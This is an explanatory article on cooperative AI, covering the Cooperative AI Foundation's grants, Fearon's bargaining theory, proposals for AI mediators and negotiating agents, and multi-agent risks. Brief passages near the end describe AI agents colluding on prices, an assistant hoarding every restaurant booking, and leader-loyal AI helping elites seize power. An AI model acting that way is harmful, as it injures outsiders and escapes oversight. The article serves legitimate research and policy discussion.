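# The Cooperative AI Foundation, Allan Dafoe and whether AI can help people and states cooperate

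## What cooperative AI is and what the Foundation funds

Cooperative AI is artificial intelligence research that aims to help people, organisations, states and machines find arrangements that leave all of them better off. The field's founding paper, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, December 2020), defined it as AI research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, improve their joint welfare. The lead author, Allan Dafoe, worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI at the University of Oxford. The other seven authors worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and one of them, Kate Larson, also worked at the University of Waterloo. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), a charity, followed in 2021 and has funded research in the field since.

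"Cooperative AI" refers to two kinds of work. One is software that helps humans agree with each other, such as a translation tool or a program that proposes compromises. The other is AI agents that bargain on behalf of humans or organisations. Agreements between states about AI, such as a treaty on its military use, are a separate subject.

### The complaint about chess and Go

Dafoe and colleagues thought that machine learning researchers had put too much effort into games in which cooperation is impossible. The famous results of the preceding years came from chess, Go, StarCraft II and two-player poker. All are two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, so the players have no reason to cooperate.

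Researchers had good reasons to like two-player zero-sum games. In these games, the strategy with the best worst-case result is also an equilibrium strategy, so neither player gains by changing strategy alone. A computer can find this strategy efficiently, and it guarantees a minimum result against any opponent. Those guarantees do not in general extend to games with more players or partly shared interests.

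To check their impression, the authors sorted papers by keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" and looked at which papers cited which. Work on pure conflict received around 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent research. They call the keywords a rough proxy. The figures suggest that machine learning puts more emphasis on pure conflict than the other fields do, though most of its multi-agent citations still went to other work.

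Their other argument is that pure conflict is rare. A standard classification of the simplest games, with two players who each have two options, contains 144 distinct games, and in the great majority the players share some interest. Adding a third player usually gives two of them a reason to work together, if only against the third. This count doesn't show how often each kind of game comes up in life, and Dafoe and colleagues offer only their belief that pure conflict is relatively rare there too. Their belief is hard to dispute, because trade, traffic and even most wars have some outcome that all parties want to avoid.

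The authors pointed to work already under way by 2020 on Hanabi, a card game in which all players win or lose together, and on alliance politics and tax policy, where interests partly clash. They wanted more work of the second kind, because trust and broken promises only become problems when the parties can gain by cheating.

### Interests and principals

One of the paper's examples illustrates most of the vocabulary. A driver has stopped in a narrow car park to wait for a space that another car is about to leave, and the cars behind cannot get past. The driver would happily let them through, but one of them might take the space.

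The joint welfare of these drivers is how well they do taken together. They have mixed motives, because everyone wants the traffic to move but more than one of them may want the space. Their situation is therefore neither pure conflict nor pure common interest, in which anything that helps one helps the others too, as with two people carrying a sofa downstairs. Letting the other cars pass while the waiting driver keeps the space would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. This doesn't happen because the passing drivers have no way to make a believable promise, so everyone can stay stuck even if nobody is stupid or malicious.

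The authors claim that, for a given situation and a given set of parties, the problem of improving joint welfare is "relatively well defined and unambiguous". This seems right when the question is whether a deal is better than no deal. It is less convincing when several deals are better than none and the parties prefer different ones, as is normal in a negotiation, because the definition does not settle who should get the larger share.

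Now suppose that the cars drive themselves. Each car is an AI agent, and its passenger is its principal. A principal is the person, organisation or state that an agent acts for. Getting the car to do what its passenger wants is what Dafoe and colleagues call a vertical coordination problem. Research on AI alignment, which tries to make a system's aims match those its user or designer intended, mostly deals with this kind of problem. Getting several principals with different aims to cooperate is a horizontal problem, which Dafoe and colleagues treat as central to cooperative AI.

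Solving the vertical problem does not solve the horizontal one. If alignment succeeds completely, a car and its passenger have a pure common interest. The car will block the lane for exactly as long as its passenger would want, and the car behind will press forward because its own passenger would want that. Both cars work perfectly, but the jam remains because the passengers' interests conflict. The same applies to two companies or governments whose agents do exactly what they are asked. According to the paper, alignment research gives too little attention to bargaining, credible communication, trust and commitment, since those matter little when only one principal counts. Cooperative AI takes the parties' basic preferences as given and largely leaves the vertical problem to others.

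Machines may also create difficulties that human drivers do not. Self-driving cars that performed well among other autonomous vehicles have struggled with assertive humans who inch forward at a junction. Learning algorithms have repeatedly found solutions that their designers neither expected nor wanted, so agents cooperating among themselves may reach arrangements, good or bad, that no human group would have reached.

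Researchers also differ in whose welfare they are trying to improve. Some take the individual perspective and try to make one party better at cooperating, for example by building a car that reads other drivers' intentions or an assistant that helps its user negotiate. The planner perspective involves designing rules for a whole population. A planner might set congestion charges, or build a navigation app that spreads drivers across routes so that they all arrive sooner, provided each driver still finds it worthwhile to follow the app. Of the paper's four groups of cooperative skills, understanding, communication and commitment roughly fit the individual perspective, while institutions fall mostly to the planner.

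Dafoe and colleagues also consider much larger problems than parking. They discuss pandemic preparation at some length and mention disarmament, nuclear war and climate change. They write that such global problems will not be the field's immediate focus, but use them to show how valuable better cooperation might eventually be.

### The Foundation and its money

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* led to the creation of a $15 million foundation, according to a page about the paper from GovAI, the centre where Dafoe worked. The Cooperative AI Foundation says it was publicly announced on 4 May 2021, when Dafoe and colleagues published a comment in *Nature*. The money came from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit that funds research on the quality of life of future generations. The nonprofit is now called Macroscopic Ventures, according to the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation*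 page.

On its 2021 website the Cooperative AI Foundation named five prospective trustees: Dafoe, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic, and Ruairi Donnelly. By 2026 it listed six. Dafoe, by then at Google DeepMind, Horvitz and Hadfield, who chairs the board, remained. The other three were Thore Graepel of Google DeepMind, Jesse Clifton of Macroscopic Ventures and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister. Dafoe and Graepel wrote the 2020 paper with six others, three of whom are advisers to the Foundation, so five of the eight people who proposed the field have a formal role in the body that funds it. *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026) gave October 2026 as the starting date for the Foundation's first chief executive, Brigit Goebelbecker, previously of the UK AI Security Institute.

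The Foundation's stated mission is to support research that makes advanced AI better at cooperating, in a way that benefits everyone. Its staff have since described this aim more cautiously. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) wrote in its strategy for that year of understanding and "controlling" cooperation. It said it avoided the word "encourage" because cooperation between AI systems is sometimes undesirable. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Chief Executive Officer* (2026), the advertisement for Goebelbecker's post, also emphasizes control and adds a second aim, to expand AI's potential to improve cooperation among humans.

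### What the grants are for

That second aim has received little of the grant money so far. The Cooperative AI Foundation described twelve grants in a list last updated in December 2024 and five more in July 2025. By then it had made another four but had not yet published the details. The seventeen grants it has described are listed below.

| Recipient | Sum | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Conitzer, Carnegie Mellon (FOCAL laboratory) | $500,000 | Game theory for advanced machine agents |
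| Foerster and Schroeder de Witt, Oxford | £166,370 | Agents that allow for each other's learning |
| Hadfield-Menell, MIT | $134,175 | Contest for agents with unfamiliar partners |
| Khan, University College London | £10,000 | Steering what other agents learn |
| Halpern, Cornell | $123,682 | Defining and signalling intentions |
| Barfuss, Bonn | €172,000 | When learning agents cooperate unprompted |
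| Gerstgrasser and Parkes, Harvard | $140,000 | Agents that lead by committing first |
| Procaccia, Harvard | $233,264 | Aligning an AI with a group of people |
| Gerstenberg and Sadigh, Stanford | $500,000 | How people judge helping and hindering |
| Jaques and Levine, Washington and Berkeley | $450,000 | Negotiation by language models |
| Chakraborty and Wellman, Michigan | $347,424 | Measuring how cooperative agents are |
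| Kleiman-Weiner, Washington | $293,574 | Norms among self-interested agents |
| Vinitsky, New York University | $150,974 | Adapting quickly to new teams |
| Taylor, Center on Long-Term Risk | £74,344 | How models acquire goals such as spite |
| Hatz, Uppsala | SEK 639,830 | Measuring coercive capabilities |
| Doshi-Velez, Harvard | $213,707 | Support for humanitarian negotiators |
| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | SEK 373,000 | AI agents and international security |

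Only one of these projects, Finale Doshi-Velez's at Harvard, is clearly a tool to help people reach agreements with each other. It concerns negotiations among many parties in humanitarian crises. The researchers plan to train software agents in a coalition-building game, in which parties form and re-form alliances over several rounds, and use the results to suggest strategies. Language models will extract the relevant facts from negotiators' unstructured case files. The researchers then plan to test the method with lay people in invented scenarios and with teams of frontline negotiators. The grant runs to 2027.

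A generous count would add Ariel Procaccia's project, also at Harvard, which asks how one AI system should act for a group whose members want different things. The system first infers each person's preferences from their behaviour and then combines them. One method is voting, in which each person's preferences supply only a ranking of the possible actions. The other is to choose the course of action with the highest Nash welfare, the product of everyone's utilities:

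u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ

Multiplying people's utilities, unlike adding them, doesn't require anyone to decide whether one person's preferences are stronger than another's. If one person reports all their utilities on a scale twice as large, the product doubles for every option and the ranking of the options stays the same. This method does address a conflict of interest among humans, but the machine resolves it without the people bargaining.

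In the Stanford project, Tobias Gerstenberg and Dorsa Sadigh ask participants whether one agent in a simulated scene helped or hindered another, in order to model how people make such judgments. The project studies people but does not give them a way to settle a dispute.

At 2025 exchange rates, the seventeen grants total roughly $3.7 million, of which about 6% went to the humanitarian project. Most of the rest went to research on how artificial agents behave towards one another or towards people. Four of the first twelve grants went to people the Foundation now lists as advisers or affiliates (Conitzer, Foerster, Jaques and Khan). *Research Grants 2025*, the Foundation's call for proposals, allows grants to people with such ties and gives external reviewers an important part in judging their applications.

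### What the Foundation asks for

According to the same call, past grants ranged from £10,000 to £385,000, with a median near £150,000. The call also limits the field to "AI for cooperation", not "cooperation for AI", so a project that used AI to help governments settle a dispute would qualify, but one that helped governments or companies work together on building AI would not necessarily qualify. The Foundation also generally turns down work on aligning one agent with one human. It is much less interested in agents that share a single goal, because it believes the most important failures occur between parties with different objectives.

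*Cooperative AI Research Grants 2025*, Caltech's notice to its researchers about the Foundation's call for proposals, lists eight research areas. The Foundation gave high priority to two of them, the capabilities of AI systems that bear on cooperation and the systems' propensities, meaning what they tend to do. "AI for Facilitating Human Cooperation" is among the other six.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *AI for Facilitating Human Cooperation* calls for tools that improve the results of negotiation, bargaining and conflict resolution, and tools for making collective decisions and designing institutions. The stakes must be high, as in climate change, armed conflict or large democracies. The AI must also deal directly with the parties' mixed motives. A program that summarises documents for a negotiating team would normally not qualify, and neither would most chatbots. The Foundation says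 it receives many unsuitable applications in this area in particular.

The scarcity of grants for human bargaining probably reflects a shortage of suitable proposals as well as the Foundation's priorities. The Foundation had trouble spending its money in general. Its *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025* (2024) records that it funded three proposals from four rounds of applications in 2024, for a total of about £660,000, less than half of the year's budget. A large majority of the applications were out of scope, which the Foundation blamed on its own failure to explain what cooperative AI is.

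Besides making grants, the Cooperative AI Foundation runs summer schools, contests and a fellowship for doctoral students. The fellowship accepted 14 of 240 applicants for 2026, according to its *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026).

### The joint call of June 2026

The largest sum on offer since the original endowment is up to $10 million for research on AI agents. The Foundation announced the fund on 11 June 2026 with Google DeepMind, the American philanthropy Schmidt Sciences and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, also supports the fund. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) opens with the question of how to keep the world safe when millions of agents, built and deployed by many actors, interact.

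Applicants could ask for up to $300,000 for exploratory work, or for between $300,000 and $1 million for more ambitious projects, in either case over one or two years. The call has four priority areas:

- realistic test environments, such as simulated marketplaces
- the science of agent networks, including how groups of agents acquire abilities or fail in ways that their members do not
- stress tests of the protocols for identity, reputation and commitment that agents on different platforms would rely on
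- methods to monitor populations of agents and limit the harm they do

All four concern populations of interacting AI agents rather than tools for human bargaining. The work on commitment protocols comes closest to human bargaining, because people who send agents to negotiate for them will need some assurance that the other side's agent can keep a promise. The selection criteria in the Cooperative AI Foundation's full call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, also favour problems that commercial interests are unlikely to solve.

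Applications closed in August, and the partners expected to name the recipients in autumn 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation had not announced any awards on its blog as of 9 September 2026.

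## The case that AI can help people and states reach agreement

Optimists about AI's role in human bargaining start from the fact that every side in a war, a strike or a lawsuit loses something by fighting, so there is usually some settlement that all of them would have preferred. If people miss these settlements because they lack information or cannot trust each other's promises, a technology that supplies information or makes promises trustworthy should help them agree.

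The theory behind this view is older than the field of cooperative AI. Fearon (1995), a political scientist, asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* why states fight when they know that war is costly. A common answer was that each side expected to gain more than it lost. Fearon pointed out that this doesn't explain why the two sides don't sign a deal dividing the prize roughly as they expect the war to divide it and sparing both the cost of fighting.

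### The bargaining range

In an invented example, two states, A and B, dispute territory worth 100. A war would give the winner all of it and inflict losses worth 10 on each side. If both think A has a 60% chance of winning, A expects 60 − 10 = 50 from a war and B expects 40 − 10 = 30. A will therefore accept any share above 50, and B will accept any deal that gives A less than 70. Any division between those figures is better for both than fighting. These deals form the bargaining range, and its width of 20 equals the two sides' combined losses from war.

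In Fearon's general version, A wins with probability p, and the war costs the two sides c_A and c_B, measured as fractions of the prize. Both sides prefer a deal to war whenever

p − c_A < A's share < p + c_B

Both costs are positive, so there is always such a deal if the two sides agree on p.

Now suppose A puts its own chance of winning at 80%, while B puts A's chance at only 50%. A expects 70 from a war, so it demands at least that. B expects 40, so it offers A at most 60. A war would be just as wasteful as before, but no deal satisfies both sides because their estimates differ by 30 percentage points, which is more than the combined losses from fighting (20% of the prize).

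A forecast that both sides trusted would restore the range. If both accepted 65%, A would settle for anything above 55 and B would concede up to 75. Partial agreement could also be enough. A forecast that moved A's estimate down to 70% and B's up to 55% would open a narrow range between 60 and 65. The forecast would not have to be accurate, because almost any shared estimate creates some range. But the estimate also affects who gets the larger share, so each side has a reason to dispute it.

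The argument also assumes that leaders do not like gambling for its own sake and that the parties can divide the prize. Fearon thought both assumptions usually hold. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, and a throne looks impossible to divide. In principle the candidates could have taken turns, but that would have broken too many conventions to be workable domestically. Mafia families have apparently managed to share out construction contracts by lottery.

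### Why the two sides don't simply ask

Fearon argues that states don't compare what they know, despite the value of a shared estimate, because each has a reason to bluff. A state that looks strong or determined gets a better deal, so a weak state will make the same announcements as a strong one, and the other side learns nothing from either. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

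States also hide their strengths. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had announced how good its army was, and states rarely publish their war plans, because an enemy who knows them will fight better.

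A government can make a warning believable by taking a risk that a less determined government would not take, such as mobilising troops. But mobilising troops also makes war more likely. Optimists hope AI can offer a safer way to share information that the other side will believe.

Two sides can also disagree when neither has secrets. Fearon accepted that analysts with the same facts might reach different conclusions because wars are complex, though he left this out of his strictly rational account. AI forecasts seem most promising for this kind of disagreement, since neither side has to reveal anything. They seem least promising when leaders enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, a problem that Fearon set aside but called very important in practice.

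### Promises that nobody can enforce

A deal can fail even when both sides agree on all the facts. Suppose A's chance of beating B will rise from 60% to 90% over the next ten years. A will then accept no less than 80, leaving B at most 20, but B expects 30 from fighting today. Ignoring what each side enjoys in the meantime, both would prefer a permanent division of 65 to 35 to an immediate war. But nothing will stop A from reopening the deal once it is stronger, so B may attack now. Fearon calls this a commitment problem and argues that it, rather than the shift in power alone, explains why a declining state might rationally start a preventive war.

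Dafoe and colleagues draw on Fearon's two causes, missing information and unreliable promises, to explain where AI could help. They illustrate unreliable promises with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Row defects** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

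If Column cooperates, Row gets 1.5 by defecting and only 1 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by defecting and loses 0.5 by cooperating. Row therefore does better by defecting whatever Column does, and Column is in the same position. So both defect and get 0, when they could each have had 1 by cooperating.

Talking does not help, because neither player is missing any information. Row wants Column to cooperate whatever Row itself plans to do, so Row would promise to cooperate even if it planned to defect. A binding promise to cooperate unconditionally would also fail, because Column could then get 1.5 by defecting. But suppose Row can bind itself to cooperate if and only if Column does. Column then gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so it cooperates. This is a conditional commitment, and only one player needs to be able to make it.

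### Four kinds of help

The 2020 paper suggests AI tools for each of its four groups of cooperative skills.

Understanding means predicting what others will do and what will follow from one's own actions. In the simplest example, one of two researchers wants to work on a particular problem and the other will work on anything as long as they work together. If the second doesn't know the first's preference, they may choose different problems and both lose out. Dafoe and colleagues propose trusted AI advisers that help people see the consequences of their actions, as the shared forecast does in the territorial dispute. They also discuss programs that learn what people want from their behaviour, demonstrations or choices between pairs of options. Such programs could help in a negotiation because people often can't state their preferences completely and may not be fully aware of them.

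Sometimes communication is enough to reach agreement. Two hunters who can only catch a stag together have no reason to lie about their plans, so all they need is a common language. The paper's main example of an AI tool that helps people communicate is machine translation. When interests conflict, the parties also need protection against lies and leaks. One option is a set of rules under which honesty is each party's best policy, and AI has already helped researchers design such rules for auctions and voting. Another is a trustworthy AI mediator.

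A third option is cryptography that lets people compute a result from data they keep private. Suppose a seller will take no less than 70 for a house and a buyer will pay up to 90. They could jointly run an encrypted program that reports only whether a deal is possible, without revealing either side's limit to the other. Encryption does not ensure that they enter their true limits, however. Dafoe and colleagues give less adversarial examples, such as medical research on many patients' records and contact tracing in a pandemic.

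The paper considers reputation, delegation to a trusted third party, contracts and hardware as ways to make commitments. An automated contract is a program that carries out an agreement when its conditions are met, for example by releasing a payment once a shipment arrives. Trusted hardware is designed to let others rely on what a device does or records. For example, tamper-proof recordings from a self-driving car's sensors could show who caused an accident. Together, such tools might let parties make detailed conditional promises without a central authority to enforce them.

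The paper's political example of conditional promises is the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact. Each American state that joins promises to give its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once enough other states have made the same promise, so no state risks acting alone. The compact needs no AI, but it shows that conditional promises can be useful to governments as well as to players of simple games.

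Institutions change the game. If the players in the Prisoner's Dilemma expect to meet again, a player who defects gains 0.5 once but can lose 1 in every later round if the other player retaliates permanently. With the payoffs above, cooperation can last if the chance of another round is at least one in three. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that people could decide what an institution should achieve and let an AI system design the rules. They also mention Polis, an online platform that works out participants' views from opinions they write in their own words, whereas a ballot would record only a ranking or a score.

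They see a drawback in letting machines design institutions. Rules found by machine learning may perform better but be harder to explain, and people may value an election partly because they can understand how it works. A treaty that no legislator could follow would have the same problem, however good its terms.

### Pandemics, disarmament and Diplomacy

Dafoe and colleagues apply all four skills to pandemic preparation. Governments need to understand each other well enough to agree on how to divide the costs fairly, when expected harm and ability to pay are uneven and hard to estimate. They need to communicate honestly about outbreaks they might prefer to hide. They need to commit to sharing supplies in a crisis, when the pressure to break such promises is greatest. They also need to build international bodies that countries will accept as legitimate. COVID-19 killed millions of people and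 caused economic damage estimated in the tens of trillions of dollars, so even a modest improvement would be worth a great deal.

The paper covers disarmament in less detail, suggesting it as an area where researchers could look for commitments that would leave all parties better off. It also mentions the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis, during which a single diplomatic message sometimes took over half a day to handle. The hotline is evidence that better communication technology can matter to rival states, though it solved only the problem of delay and did not prevent bluffing. The paper is a research agenda and does not test any of its tools in a real negotiation.

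Dafoe and five co-authors, including Horvitz and Hadfield, put the case to a wider audience in their *Nature* comment of May 2021, "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground". *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), a news item from Larson's department, the Cheriton School of Computer Science, summarises their argument. They argued that AI systems already deal with billions of people every day but have little understanding of them. They thought cooperative intelligence was unlikely to appear as a by-product of other AI research, so they called for work on cooperative games, on norms, and on tools and infrastructure that help people cooperate.

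The comment distinguishes cooperation among AI systems, between AI systems and humans, and among humans with AI's help, according to a summary in the *Alignment Newsletter* by Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind. Shah illustrates the first kind with Diplomacy, a board game in which players form and break alliances as they compete for control of Europe. The game is a good example because players need allies to win but cannot enforce their agreements. For cooperation among humans, the example is again machine translation.

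Shah was most hopeful about AI that promotes cooperation between others, including humans, because there is so much room for improvement. Shah thought it could help with biological risks, nuclear war and climate change. Shah also saw an AI agent that negotiates for someone as almost a special case of this, since the agent may negotiate better than that person would have. The distinction between a tool and an agent therefore matters less, provided that the agent does what the person wants.

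### Agents that bargain for people

Recent statements of the optimistic view are mostly about AI agents. Séb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their dispute privately if bargaining were cheap enough. Bargaining is usually too expensive, because people have to find everyone affected, negotiate with them and enforce the result. Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, imagines that everyone has a personal AI agent that does all this at very little cost.

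In one of Krier's examples, a child with asthma lives on a street that delivery trucks use. The family's AI agent announces a price for driving down the street. The truck's agent compares the price with the cost of another route, then pays or goes around. A neighbour in labour rushing to hospital would not be charged. People rarely bargain over such things today because bargaining would take more effort than the deal is worth.

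Krier also considers a developer who needs the consent of every homeowner in a neighbourhood, any one of whom could hold out for an absurd sum. Krier proposes that each homeowner privately enter the lowest payment they would accept, and that software turn the figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer with a common price. Krier argues that exaggerating would then risk the deal without raising anyone's payment. That argument seems doubtful for a homeowner whose own figure sets the common price. Krier also proposes a recurring tax on the value each owner claims, to make exaggeration expensive.

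Krier concedes that easier bargaining does not settle who should have which rights at the start. A poor farmer who needs cash may sell the right to clean air for very little. Krier would leave those starting rights to law and democratic politics, and suggests publicly funded agents for people who can't afford their own.

In the essay, Krier says only that agents might "perhaps one day" help with disputes between states. This limitation is important because the agents depend on courts to enforce their contracts, and states have no equivalent authority above them. Two rival governments can also already talk to each other easily, so the time and effort of bargaining are probably not what stops them from agreeing. The argument fits climate negotiations better, since they involve nearly two hundred governments and many possible trades.

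Others have applied the same idea to ordinary transactions. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British funder ARIA, describes agents as "faithful representatives" that would find partners, negotiate and check results for people. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter by economists, examines how such agents could change digital markets. Neither work depends on states finding it easier to agree.

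*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, by the research organisation Forethought, covers both tools and agents and lists helping nations avoid wars as a possible benefit. Forethought describes a facilitation tool for groups of 3 to 300 people. The tool would interview each member privately, map where members agree and disagree, propose a decision and revise it in response to complaints, but the humans would still make the decision.

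Forethought's system for automated negotiation gives each party an AI delegate and uses a neutral AI mediator between them. Each delegate asks its party what matters most, chooses a strategy and checks back when it needs a decision. The mediator receives confidential information from every side, looks for a deal that all of them would welcome and proposes it without revealing what they disclosed. This responds directly to Fearon's first problem, though Forethought accepts that parties will sometimes still gain by misleading the mediator.

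A third proposal, confidential monitoring, addresses the risk that one side will break an agreement. Two organisations would agree on a list of questions, and an AI auditor would inspect one organisation's records to answer them. Both would receive its report, which would also state whether the auditor had enough access and whether anyone had tried to mislead it. The auditor's operators would then delete the data. In arms control, this might let a government show that it was keeping an agreement without opening its military files to a rival.

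Forethought considers group facilitation feasible now, but thinks current systems cannot provide the security that high-stakes negotiation requires. It expects diplomats to adopt these technologies more slowly than businesses, and suggests starting with small disputes, such as those over the office thermostat.

### AI as an enforcer between rival powers

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) raises the possibility that AI agents will replace human negotiators in diplomacy and business. Earlier proposals for trustworthy software agents had them reveal their exact preferences or program code to each other. The paper suggests that agents built on language models could instead make commitments based on values, and could judge a proposed agreement by whether they can justify it to every party. It leaves open how to check a negotiator's integrity.

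*Freeing Thucydides*, an online essay that its author labels speculative, makes the boldest claim about states. The title refers to the danger of war when a rising power, like the growing state A in the example, threatens to overtake a dominant one. The essay combines Fearon's account with political scientist Robert Powell's work on commitment, and concludes that rival powers lack an enforcer they can trust. Citizens can rely on each other's contracts because a state punishes those who break them. Advanced AI systems might do the same for states if governments gave them control of weapons and had strong guarantees that the systems would follow agreed rules indefinitely.

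The plan requires AI systems that can work out such a deal and leaders who trust them. The author thinks AI systems could check each other in ways that governments cannot, for example by jointly training a successor or inspecting each other's internal parameters. They would need only enough certainty to make the deal better than the alternative. Leaders might gradually come to trust the systems, since they would already be relying on AI to run their armies and economies. Small agreements could then grow into comprehensive ones.

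The author cites the American states, which gave up control of hard power to a federal government, as a historical precedent. The example is only partly reassuring, because those states fought a civil war within a century. The author also acknowledges that rapid AI progress could make promises between states harder to trust, and that a settlement could permanently favour whoever held power at the time. AI systems loyal to leaders rather than to their countries could let those leaders agree among themselves to take everything from everyone else.

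## Why better tools may not bring more agreement

Some of the strongest doubts about whether AI can help people agree come from the researchers who proposed the idea. Dafoe and colleagues devoted the last part of their 2020 paper to the harm that better cooperation might do. Some of the same researchers later raised a different problem, which is that two rivals may still fail to agree even when both have excellent tools.

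### Cooperation at someone else's expense

Cooperation can harm outsiders, which is one of three downsides that Dafoe and colleagues describe. Companies that fix prices are cooperating, and so are criminals who use an anonymous website to rate each other's reliability. Both groups gain, but their customers or victims lose. Similarly, a country that becomes more united may become more dangerous to its rivals.

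Another reason is that cooperative skills are also useful for coercion, which means getting something from another party by threats or force. Knowing what each side fears can help a mediator look for terms that both could bear, but it can also help a blackmailer. A negotiator who learns how to make honest messages believable can use the same skill to lie. A government that finds a way to bind itself to its promises can also use it to commit to threats.

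It may be hard to teach AI to cooperate without also teaching it harmful skills, because cooperation often depends on punishment and rivalry. Contracts work because each party accepts a penalty for breaking them. Competition between groups has plausibly driven much of the growth in cooperation within groups, in evolution and in human history. Developers might find that AI agents learn teamwork best when teams compete, which would also teach them to fight.

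### Would everyone benefit?

Dafoe and colleagues still expect that large increases in cooperative competence, if many parties share them, will tend to raise welfare overall. They call this the "Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial". Cooperative competence is the ability to find, agree on and keep to arrangements that benefit those involved. They support the hypothesis with two theoretical arguments and one from history. All three look weaker if one state gets the tools well before its rivals.

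One argument is that cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate, while harm to outsiders is only a side effect. If almost everyone gets better at cooperating, almost everyone belongs to some group that gains, so the benefits will probably outweigh the harm. The authors call this plausible but say it depends on the social context. If only one state has the tools, most of the world is outsiders. That state might use them to hold together an alliance against a rival that lacks them. The rival would still sign only deals it preferred to no deal, but the alliance could make no deal much worse for it.

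The authors also argue that cooperative skills add up, because everyone benefits from having more capable partners, while gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out. If two chess players take the same lessons, neither becomes much more likely to beat the other. But if only one takes lessons, that player wins more often.

The authors admit that their chess comparison works best for coercion that only moves wealth from one party to another. For coercion that destroys things, they rely on deterrence. They point out that the world has not suffered more destruction since the invention of nuclear weapons, because leaders who have them have become more careful with each other. This is a fair point about rivals who are both armed, but the only country to use nuclear weapons in war did so when no other country had them. Even the prospect of a lead could be dangerous, since a state that expects to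 fall behind has the motive for preventive war that Fearon described.

The historical argument is that larger cooperative groups have generally done better than smaller groups that lived by parasitism or rivalry. Single cells gave way to organisms and colonies, and tribes to cities, states and global trade. But this history is better evidence that cooperative groups succeed than that everyone gains when they do, because a group can succeed without benefiting the people it absorbs or displaces. Many large states grew by conquest, which is what neighbours would fear from a state with a long lead in AI.

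Dafoe and colleagues ask whether researchers could favour tools that help cooperation more than coercion. Ordinary talk may be fairly safe, because a party that keeps losing by listening can stop listening. Trusted mediators, and hardware that verifies what a device has observed, may help honest parties more than liars. They also tentatively suggest that commitment devices requiring every party's consent may be safer than those that let one party bind itself alone.

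### When both sides have AI

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, considered what could go wrong when many parties use AI agents. Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation and the University of Oxford led the report, which has 44 authors. Edward Hughes and Joel Leibo, who also worked on the 2020 paper, led the section on conflict with Jesse Clifton. Kate Larson, who worked on the 2020 paper too, advised on that section. Séb Krier, who wrote the hopeful essay on bargaining by personal agents, advised on other sections. Dafoe is not an author, but the authors thank him in the acknowledgements for helpful discussions. Not all of the authors endorse every claim in the report.

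They describe three ways in which groups of agents can fail:

- Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal get in each other's way. In one experiment, two language models had to clear a path for an emergency vehicle. After training on American and Indian driving rules respectively, they failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.
- Conflict happens when agents with partly different goals fail to cooperate.
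- Collusion happens when agents cooperate although they are supposed to compete. When German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors.

Hammond and colleagues define conflict broadly, as any outcome in a mixed-motive situation that could have been better for one party without being worse for another. This includes wars and lawsuits, but also overfishing and a race between governments to weaken their regulations. The definition is sensible for studying missed agreements, but it means that a warning about more "conflict" is not necessarily about violence.

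The authors accept that AI could help resolve conflicts by searching through more possible deals than people can, monitoring whether the parties keep their agreements, or acting as a mediator. They add that suitably robust AI systems might make fewer errors of judgement than human leaders in a crisis. Their main worry is that people in a conflict will also want AI that gives them an advantage. In one of their milder examples, a personal assistant does its job perfectly by reserving a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later, which leaves everyone else without a table. The authors conclude that handing decisions to more advanced agents might make conflict faster and more widespread.

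"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI", a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, predicts that miscoordination will become less common as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about each other, because agents that share a goal have no reason to mislead each other. It does not predict the same for conflict and collusion, which could get worse as AI improves. For example, a negotiator who is unsure of the other side's limit must choose between asking for more and reducing the risk of a refusal. Such failures come from the parties' incentives, so greater intelligence may not prevent them.

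In an invented example, Country 1 and Country 2 dispute territory worth 100, and a war would do each of them damage worth 10. Country 1 doesn't know whether Country 2 is weak or strong. It would have a 70% chance of beating a weak opponent and a 40% chance of beating a strong one. A weak Country 2 will therefore accept 20, while a strong one will insist on 50.

Country 1 can guarantee peace by offering 50, which leaves it with 50. It can instead offer 20, which leaves it with 80 if Country 2 is weak but leads to a war worth 40 − 10 = 30 to it if Country 2 is strong. If it thinks the two cases are equally likely, the low offer is worth 55 on average, so a perfectly rational Country 1 will accept a 50% risk of war. A cleverer adviser would recommend the same offer unless it could find out how strong Country 2 was.

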